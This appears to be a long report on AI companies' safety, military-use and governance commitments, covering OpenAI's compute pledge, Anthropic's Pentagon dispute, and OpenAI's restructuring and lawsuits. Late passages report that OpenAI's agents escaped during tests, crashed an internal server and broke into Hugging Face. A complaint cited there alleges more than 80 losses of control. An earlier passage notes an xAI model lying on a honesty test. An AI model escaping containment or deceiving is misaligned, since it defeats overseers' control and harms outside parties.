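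Williams and Freund point out that a pause by even one company would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and might have pushed governments and other companies to act. A report that admits a high level of risk while defending the release is unlikely to have the same effect. Nobody knows how rivals would respond to a long pause, because no leading company has tried one.

By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing development together, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each proposal required several well-funded companies in different countries to stop at the same time, on terms they could verify. None defined what would start or end the pause. These promises are untested so far, and as written they let every company wait for the others.

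### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

A promise of money, staff or computing power is in principle easier to check than a promise to be careful. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years.

The promised amount was fixed, so it would fall below a fifth of OpenAI's computing as the company bought more chips. OpenAI set no yearly schedule and did not publish its total computing, so outsiders could not check its progress. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised amount and that managers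 had repeatedly turned down its requests.

On that evidence, OpenAI dropped the pledge. It could still argue that it will have provided the full amount by the end of the four years in July 2027, since its other teams have continued to study the problem. But it would need to publish the figures to make that argument convincing.

A similar dispute arose in August 2026 over the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team and divided its work among existing teams before a planned stock-market listing. The updated version of *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this. The company said that the leaders for biological, cyber and self-improvement risks all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that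 the work continues, so OpenAI has kept its promise to do these assessments, but they disagree about whether one team still has an overview of all the risks.

Anthropic's 2023 promise to keep enough money for a pause does not appear among the governance commitments in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company described its new safety goals as public targets, not "hard commitments". Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum level of staff or investment for those goals.

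### What companies did when a model came close to the line

The companies have behaved better than their changes of wording might suggest. In May 2025 Anthropic could not tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed its biological weapons threshold, but it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. These included classifiers, separate AI programs that check questions and answers for dangerous material. Anthropic has kept this commitment and still promises, without reference to competitors, to maintain protections at least as strong. Anthropic's policy had set a deadline for its staff. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

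Other companies interpreted their rules narrowly when a model was ready to ship. Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, monitors changes to AI companies' policies and has collected several such cases from 2025 and 2026.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. Critics said this rating required safeguards to stop the model itself from acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It had no reliable way to measure that ability. This interpretation narrowed the promise without changing the text. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the original wording was clear.

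xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had set an unusually precise limit: it would not release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. About a week after publishing that rule in August 2025, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to coding models. This also narrowed the promise, and not very plausibly, because a coding model that acts on its own may have more opportunity to do harm than one that only chats. A later xAI model scored 49%.

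It is less clear whether Google kept its commitment. Its framework calls for new tests when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. When asked for new risk assessments, Google first pointed to the older model's, then said it had done additional tests that confirmed the new version was safe. If so, it kept its promise to test, but it published no results at the time, so outsiders could not check them.

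Anthropic has also shown restraint. It did not immediately offer its Mythos model to the general public after the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and it waited until June 2026 to release a related model, Fable 5, with extra safeguards. The thresholds in version 3.0 of its policy did not include cyberattacks, so Anthropic appears to have gone further than the policy required.

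Anthropic also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the Future of Life Institute. The pause it had promised in 2023 could have cost far more, because it would have lasted until the missing safeguards were ready, however long that took.

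## Have bans on military use lasted?

The large AI companies have mostly relaxed their rules on military work. Google and OpenAI removed their broadest bans, and Meta exempted the US government and its contractors from its ban. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but, unusually, refused to drop two narrow ones, and the Pentagon stopped doing business with it as a result.

Bans on military use vary widely in scope. Under a total ban, a company can't help an army even with its medical records. A ban on weapons allows that kind of help but forbids work meant to injure people. A ban on fully autonomous weapons is much narrower, because it lets a model suggest targets as long as a person decides whether to attack. Some companies also forbid mass surveillance of their own country's citizens, which can involve police and intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces.

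### Google, OpenAI and Meta

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and Google decided not to renew the contract. That June it published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies mainly meant to injure people, and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Google did not promise a total ban on military work, and said in the same document that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

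Google removed the whole list on 4 February 2025. In its new principles, it promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but doesn't rule out any particular use. In the announcement, Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should build AI that "supports national security". Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of its sale to Google in 2014, co-wrote the announcement. In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

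OpenAI's usage policies prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024, when OpenAI deleted the second phrase but kept a rule against using its service to "develop or use weapons". It explained that some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with the Pentagon's research agency, fitted its mission. In December 2024 it agreed to help Anduril, a weapons maker, improve systems that defend against drones. Many people would consider that a good use of AI, but it is hard to reconcile with a plain reading of the rule.

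Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids military use and espionage. On 4 November 2024 Meta announced an exception for US defence and security agencies and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin, and it later added several allied governments. Days before the announcement, reporters had revealed that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on an early Llama model. Meta called that use unauthorised but could not take back the weights, which anyone could copy. The ban had mainly restrained organisations willing to follow the licence, including American ones.

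### What Anthropic gave up

In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usual rules for selected government agencies. The agencies could, for instance, use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but not to design or use weapons or carry out malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 its terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic then agreed to remove every limit except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, both of which had been in its military terms from the start.

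| Company | All military use | Weapons | Fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Never banned | Banned in 2018, dropped in 2025 | No separate ban in its AI Principles |
| OpenAI | Banned until January 2024 | Kept in its public policy; the Pentagon has its own terms | Some limits in its 2026 Pentagon agreement |
| Meta | Banned by the Llama licence, with exceptions since November 2024 | Same as for all military use | No separate ban for the exempted users |
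| Anthropic | Exceptions for selected agencies since 2024 | Banned in 2024; offered to drop the ban by 2026 | Kept |

### The demand and the refusal

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its limits on Claude's use with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

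Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two bans. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a mistake could be disastrous. Anthropic also argued that AI had made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous. Better models might one day be reliable enough for autonomous warfare, but they would probably strengthen the objection to surveillance.

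Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

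Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then ordered that the company be designated a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to defence.

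Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it had kept red lines against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, partly by writing existing law and Pentagon policy into the contract. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer, but a contract limit that repeats existing law does add little protection.

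Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. The same morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against the company, emailed Amodei that "I think we are very close here", referring to a draft contract.

### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two statutes, and challenges to the two designations go to different courts.

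In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the first statute, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. A four-page memo by Michael contained the whole official rationale. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and she did not hold that it had to accept Anthropic's terms.

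The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave the Pentagon much more latitude. On 8 April it declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the technology's unpredictability and distrust of its supplier might justify the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

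Those two judges ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, and the third, Karen Henderson, dissented. The majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the contract allowed, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse expected the full court to take it because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*,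 2026).

Meanwhile, the second designation is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a fast-tracked switch to other suppliers. But in April, news organisations reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Can a company know how the military used its model?

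Anthropic has kept its two bans in its contracts, but it can't check whether the military obeys them. The California ruling describes the bans as purely contractual. Once Anthropic has supplied a model for military systems, it can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The military version of Claude records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores. These limits helped Anthropic in the California case, because they undermined the claim that it might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. They also mean Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only if the Pentagon, a contractor or a journalist told it.

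A strike on a school in Minab, Iran, reportedly killed about 120 children, and reports linked Claude to the attack. When journalists pressed Amodei about it, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, according to the Future of Life Institute. But he maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

Amodei could not have confirmed that from Anthropic's own records, so he must have been relying on what others said or on how the military normally works. Even if he was right, his answer shows how little the ban covers. If a model proposed hundreds of targets and an officer approved each one after a few seconds, that might not break Anthropic's rule.

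The strike also featured in the institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. Its reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", and the institute advised the company to establish stronger safeguards for military use. The reviewers also called the industry's turn to military work an emerging risk. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. Google, however, had allowed some military work all along. The index also notes US allegations that leading Chinese AI companies have military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny.

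The index gives no separate grade for military use. Military use is one of nine indicators in an area called "current harms", which also covers privacy and safety tests. Anthropic got the best grade in that area, a B-, despite the criticism, so the grade is a poor guide to what the reviewers thought of its military work.

A supplier may also be penalized for asking how the military is using its model. In his memo, Michael complained, among other things, that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. He later said that an Anthropic executive had raised the matter with a software contractor. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job. Before the sanctions, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude during such operations.

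Anthropic could in principle enforce its bans by training future models to refuse forbidden tasks. But the Pentagon already feared that Anthropic would secretly alter a new version of Claude to reflect Anthropic's moral judgements. The Pentagon's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). Openly agreed refusals would differ from secret ones, and the Pentagon tests each model before using it. Still, the Pentagon insists on all lawful uses, so it is unlikely to buy a model that refuses some of them.

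A total ban is much easier to verify than a narrow one, because outsiders need only find out whether the company works for the military. Even that can be difficult. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) relied on records that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. To check a ban on autonomous weapons, outsiders would also need to know what happened in a particular operation, which the government will usually keep secret.

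### National defence and democratic control

The main argument for loosening the bans is that hostile countries will use AI in war whether or not American companies help the US military. A total ban also blocks work that few people object to, such as protecting hospitals from cyberattacks. These are good reasons to abandon a total ban, and perhaps a ban on weapons too, since a country may need weapons to defend itself. They are weaker reasons to allow fully autonomous weapons if the company that built the model thinks it would make serious mistakes.

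Another argument is that elected leaders should control the military. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argued that Lin had underestimated the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

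As an example of that uncertainty, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander under attack might not have time to call.

Still, refusing to sell a product for one purpose doesn't give a company control of the military. Amodei acknowledged that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Democratic control also involves more than the president and the defense secretary. Congress could pass a law on AI surveillance, but until it does, allowing "all lawful uses" largely leaves the executive branch to judge in secret whether its own conduct is lawful.

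Employees had also relied on the original promises. Someone who joined Google after 2018 could reasonably expect that their work would not go into weapons. In May 2024 almost 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter that cited the AI Principles and asked the company to end its military contracts. Nine months later Google removed the passage that supported their request. The employees could resign or protest, but no contract entitled them to the old rule.

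Employees' reliance on a ban is a reason for a company to give notice before dropping it, explain why, and let staff move to other work. It may not justify keeping the ban forever, since a war or a new threat can change what a reasonable person would promise. Google gave geopolitical reasons for dropping its ban, and by then it was also competing for Pentagon contracts.

### When the customer is a government

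The Pentagon took its business elsewhere, as any customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can, but the government also tried to take away Anthropic's other customers. More than 100 businesses asked Anthropic what the sanctions meant for them. The company estimated that the full sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the $200 million agreement. It is much harder for a company to plan for losing contracts with everyone who works for the same customer than for losing the one contract it refuses.

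The government has other powers that no private buyer has. It threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the model, can classify evidence of a breach, and writes many of the rules that determine which uses are lawful. Current Pentagon policy requires human judgement over the use of force but doesn't forbid autonomous weapons, and the department can revise it itself.

The courts have only partly restrained these powers. Lin struck down the government-wide ban. She also struck down the order to contractors, finding no legal authority for it. The D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. If that ruling stands, the Pentagon may treat an AI company's insistence on a use restriction as evidence that its product is a security threat, so the company risks more than losing the sale.

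## Who could enforce OpenAI's nonprofit purpose after it became a business?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the only outsiders with a clear right to enforce OpenAI's nonprofit purpose. The founders wrote this purpose into a corporate charter, which is harder to change than Google's AI Principles or a company's usage policy. The nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days. Elon Musk's lawsuit over the purpose failed in 2026 because he had sued too late, so no court decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

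### From a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI started in December 2015 with donors but no investors. Under its certificate of incorporation, its purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI, and it could not be run for anyone's private gain. Because it had no shareholders, the sitting directors elected new directors. Elon Musk and Sam Altman were the first co-chairs. Musk gave about $38 million, a third of it in office rent, according to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling that sent his lawsuit to trial (copy on FindLaw).

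By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people. Musk threatened to stop donating unless the others committed to staying with the nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. Greg Brockman also reassured Musk, but wrote in his private notes that November that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He added that if they became a benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie".

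Musk left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, and then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Investors and staff could take profits up to a cap, which was more than $250 billion in total, and the nonprofit would get the rest. Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, and up to $60 billion on another $10 billion it invested in 2023. The $60 billion limit was to grow by 20% a year from 2025, so it would have doubled in about four years.

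In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and run charitable programmes in health care, education and science. Under pressure from the two attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The new structure took effect in October 2025, when the company became a public benefit corporation and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee and two advocacy groups, compares the old and new arrangements in detail.

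| | 2015 nonprofit | 2019 capped-profit company | 2025 public benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the directors | The sitting directors | The nonprofit's own board controlled the company | The nonprofit appoints them; other shareholders can remove some |
| What investors could receive | Nothing; it had only donors | Profits up to a cap | Profits without a cap |
| What the nonprofit could veto | Anything, since it did the work itself | In principle, any decision | Safety and security decisions, a new mission, a sale of the company, and some changes to its shares and governance |
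| The nonprofit's financial share | Any surplus | Reportedly about 2%, plus everything above the cap | 26%, plus more shares if the company's value rises enough |

### Why the board could not dismiss Altman

The nonprofit's board had full legal control when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. No investor sat on the board, and OpenAI had warned investors that its duty to the mission came before profit.

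Microsoft quickly offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the directors resigned, and some investors considered suing. Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, lost their seats, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

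The directors could choose who ran OpenAI, but they couldn't make anyone work for that person. The staff had been employees of the for-profit company since 2019. Many held stakes in it and were about to sell some at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Microsoft supplied the computers and had a licence to the technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the laboratory in-house. If the board had held out, the nonprofit might have been left controlling a company with hardly any staff.

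The board had also given employees almost no explanation, and it lost allies as a result. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman had created distrust among senior executives. But she had wanted him to stay, and said the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that the old board had fired Altman because it no longer trusted him, not over product safety or OpenAI's finances. The crisis therefore didn't test whether the board could stop a dangerous release. Stopping a release might be easier than removing a popular chief executive, since few employees would resign over a delay of a few weeks.

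### Who may sue over a charity's purpose

A charitable trust arises when someone gives property and makes clear that the recipient must use it for a particular charitable purpose. If a trustee misuses the money in a family trust, the relatives who should have received it can sue, but a charity may have far too many beneficiaries for that. Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

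In California, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust until 1964. That year the state's supreme court also allowed lawsuits by people with a "special interest" in the trust, such as its trustees, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official. The court still did not let the general public sue, to protect charities from "harassing litigation".

Donors usually can't sue because an ordinary gift gives them no further say over the money. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract is like a parent who can't choose whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. Donors who attach a specific condition to a gift have a better case. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue a university for allegedly failing to fill a professorship the donor had funded with someone who had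 the qualifications the donor specified.

Musk had no such detailed agreement. He gave partly through donor-advised funds, which own the money once it is contributed and let the donor only advise on where it goes. He argued that his gifts nevertheless came with the conditions that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and be open source.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk brought the case in federal court in August 2024. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block OpenAI's conversion while the case continued, because it was "a toss-up" whether his gifts had created a trust (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). If they had created one, she wrote, the balance "would certainly tip" towards him.

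In January 2026 she ruled that a donor who creates a charitable trust may sue to enforce it. Musk did not lose that right by using intermediaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. He still had to prove that he had attached the two conditions. When the trial opened in April, the remaining claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Fortune (2026) explained that a jury would give an advisory verdict and the judge would make the final decision.

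Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. It said Musk had left after failing to get control of the company, and had sued only after OpenAI became successful and he had founded a competitor, xAI.

The jurors never reached those arguments. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so he had to show that the breach, or his discovery of it, dated from August 2021 or later. He said the breach was complete, or at least known to him, only when Microsoft invested in 2023 and OpenAI removed its limits on profits. Microsoft's return was still limited, although the limit was rising rapidly. OpenAI pointed out that the for-profit company had existed since 2019. Altman had sent Musk draft terms for it in August 2018.

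On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The verdict came while an expert was explaining to the judge how he had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims, saying that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December.

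The time limit is a serious obstacle for donors to a charity that commercializes gradually. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit was still in charge and would receive all profits above the cap. By 2024 the change was much clearer, but the jury thought he should have sued years earlier. California's attorney general has more time, because state law allows ten years to sue over misuse of charitable assets.

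### The conditions California and Delaware obtained

The attorneys general could also act before the conversion happened. OpenAI needed investors to trust the new structure, and investors would have been wary of shares that a state was asking a court to cancel. Kathy Jennings of Delaware spent a year reviewing the deal and hired an investment bank to analyse it. She and Rob Bonta of California then agreed not to object, on nearly identical conditions. The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains California's conditions.

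The Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as it keeps them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell itself or its main assets, issue most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors, or weaken the special shares. Other shareholders can help remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but they can't remove more than a third of the board in a year. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, they would need about nine-tenths of the remaining shares.

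Safety has more protection than the rest of the mission. When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the right to approve the company's actions in this area, and can halt even a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

In decisions that don't concern "safety and security", OpenAI's directors may weigh the mission against profit, as in any Delaware public benefit corporation. OpenAI has therefore narrowed its original promise of nonprofit control. It has not published its definition of "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell, for example, whether the safety and security committee had a say in the Pentagon contract.

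Most of the Foundation directors who supervise the company also sit on its board. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. The others may serve on both boards if they take annual training on their duties to each. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who is independent.

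The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares or a move out of California. This gives him time to object but no veto, so he would have to go to court if OpenAI went ahead anyway. The company must also publish an annual report on its mission, and its senior managers must be available to meet his office every quarter.

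Whether one of OpenAI's older promises is legally binding is uncertain and has not yet been tested. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that if another careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. The company must publish this charter and use its principles, but Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation.

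### The first year

The committee has used its power. Kolter testified at Musk's trial that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said there had been no pushback. He didn't give details of the delays, so it is hard to tell how much they hurt OpenAI, but they are better evidence of practical control than anything from 2023.

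OpenAI also had a year to appoint a second Foundation director who didn't sit on the company's board. It did so seven weeks early, on 9 September 2026, choosing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI. The Foundation's nine directors other than Christiano and Kolter sit on both boards. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

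Shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain (2026) assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 conditions. The coalition found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed it compliant with eight more, mostly because nobody had seen evidence to the contrary. It found OpenAI potentially noncompliant with three, and rated one condition as partly met and one as uncertain. The other two, a new director and the first annual report, were not yet due. OpenAI has since appointed the director.

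The three conditions that OpenAI may have broken require directors to put safety first, the Foundation to have enough resources, and most of the company's directors to be really independent. The coalition found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety", even though the nonprofit's main remaining power is over safety.

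The arrangement faced its hardest challenge so far when OpenAI's agents escaped during tests and eventually broke into Hugging Face in July. On 27 June OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests could continue. A week later the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed testing after repairing it. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these warnings. If nobody did, the committee's power to intervene was of little use. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

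The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by campaigners who had complained to Bonta about OpenAI's board in May 2026, is harsher. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The campaigners, who cite Not For Private Gain as a separate group, also list business dealings that could divide the directors' loyalties. Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI partner.

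The two groups of critics disagree about whether OpenAI changed its mission during the restructuring. The report card says OpenAI removed safety from its mission, and cites a change in the wording of its mission statement. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI complied with the condition that its mission stay the same. The memorandum protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so changing other descriptions of the mission would not violate the memorandum.

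### Does the conversion pay for the mission?

OpenAI argues that its mission needs more money than donors would give. Its lawyers told the jury that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. A nonprofit that couldn't afford to train leading models would probably have had little influence over them. In April 2025, a group of charities and labour leaders asked Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its commitment to its founding principles.

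OpenAI also says that the Foundation remains in control and is now one of the best-resourced nonprofits ever. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the conversion and close to $200 billion by September 2026. OpenAI has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and helping society withstand the risks of AI.

Whether the Foundation gained from the deal depends on how profitable OpenAI becomes. The figures here assume the old cap was exactly $250 billion and leave out the nonprofit's small direct stake and the extra shares it may receive under the new rules. If OpenAI paid out $200 billion in profits over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules and would get $52 billion under the new ones. If it paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $750 billion and would now get $260 billion. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under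 either arrangement if OpenAI paid out about $340 billion.

The cap therefore mattered most if AGI proved as lucrative as OpenAI's founders thought it might. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in May 2026, which suggests they expect it to earn more than $340 billion, though later investments had probably raised the cap. The Foundation may get extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when it should be cautious.

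The Foundation has been slow to spend its new wealth. In March 2026 it planned to give away at least $1 billion over the next year, about half a percent of its stake, while American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5%. The slowness is partly excusable because shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell. OpenAI's planned stock-market listing would make them easier to sell, but would also bring in many more shareholders with no interest in the mission.

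OpenAI's claim that the Foundation is in control is accurate for safety decisions and the appointment of directors, but the Foundation no longer runs the rest of the business. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* points out that the Foundation's earlier control had not prevented a series of scandals. Restoring the 2019 structure therefore might not have achieved much.

### California goes to court

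Attorney General Bonta approved the conversion in October 2025, saying his office had won concessions that ensured "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). On 16 November 2026 he sued both the Foundation and the company, accusing them of putting growth ahead of safety. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

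Bonta sued under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply even to businesses with no charitable purpose, so he doesn't have to prove that the Foundation's directors put profit before the mission. To prove that, he would need to know what they had learned about the escapes and why they acted as they did. OpenAI promised in the memorandum to give his office "timely information" about its operations, but *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he now accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

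## Do benefit corporations, trusts and takeover terms protect a research mission?

Benefit-corporation law lets directors put a mission ahead of profit but rarely requires them to. Anthropic added a trust that chooses most of its board, though the trust is not known to have blocked anything the managers wanted. DeepMind relied on terms it negotiated when Google bought it in 2014, and most of them did not last.

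### What the law asks of directors

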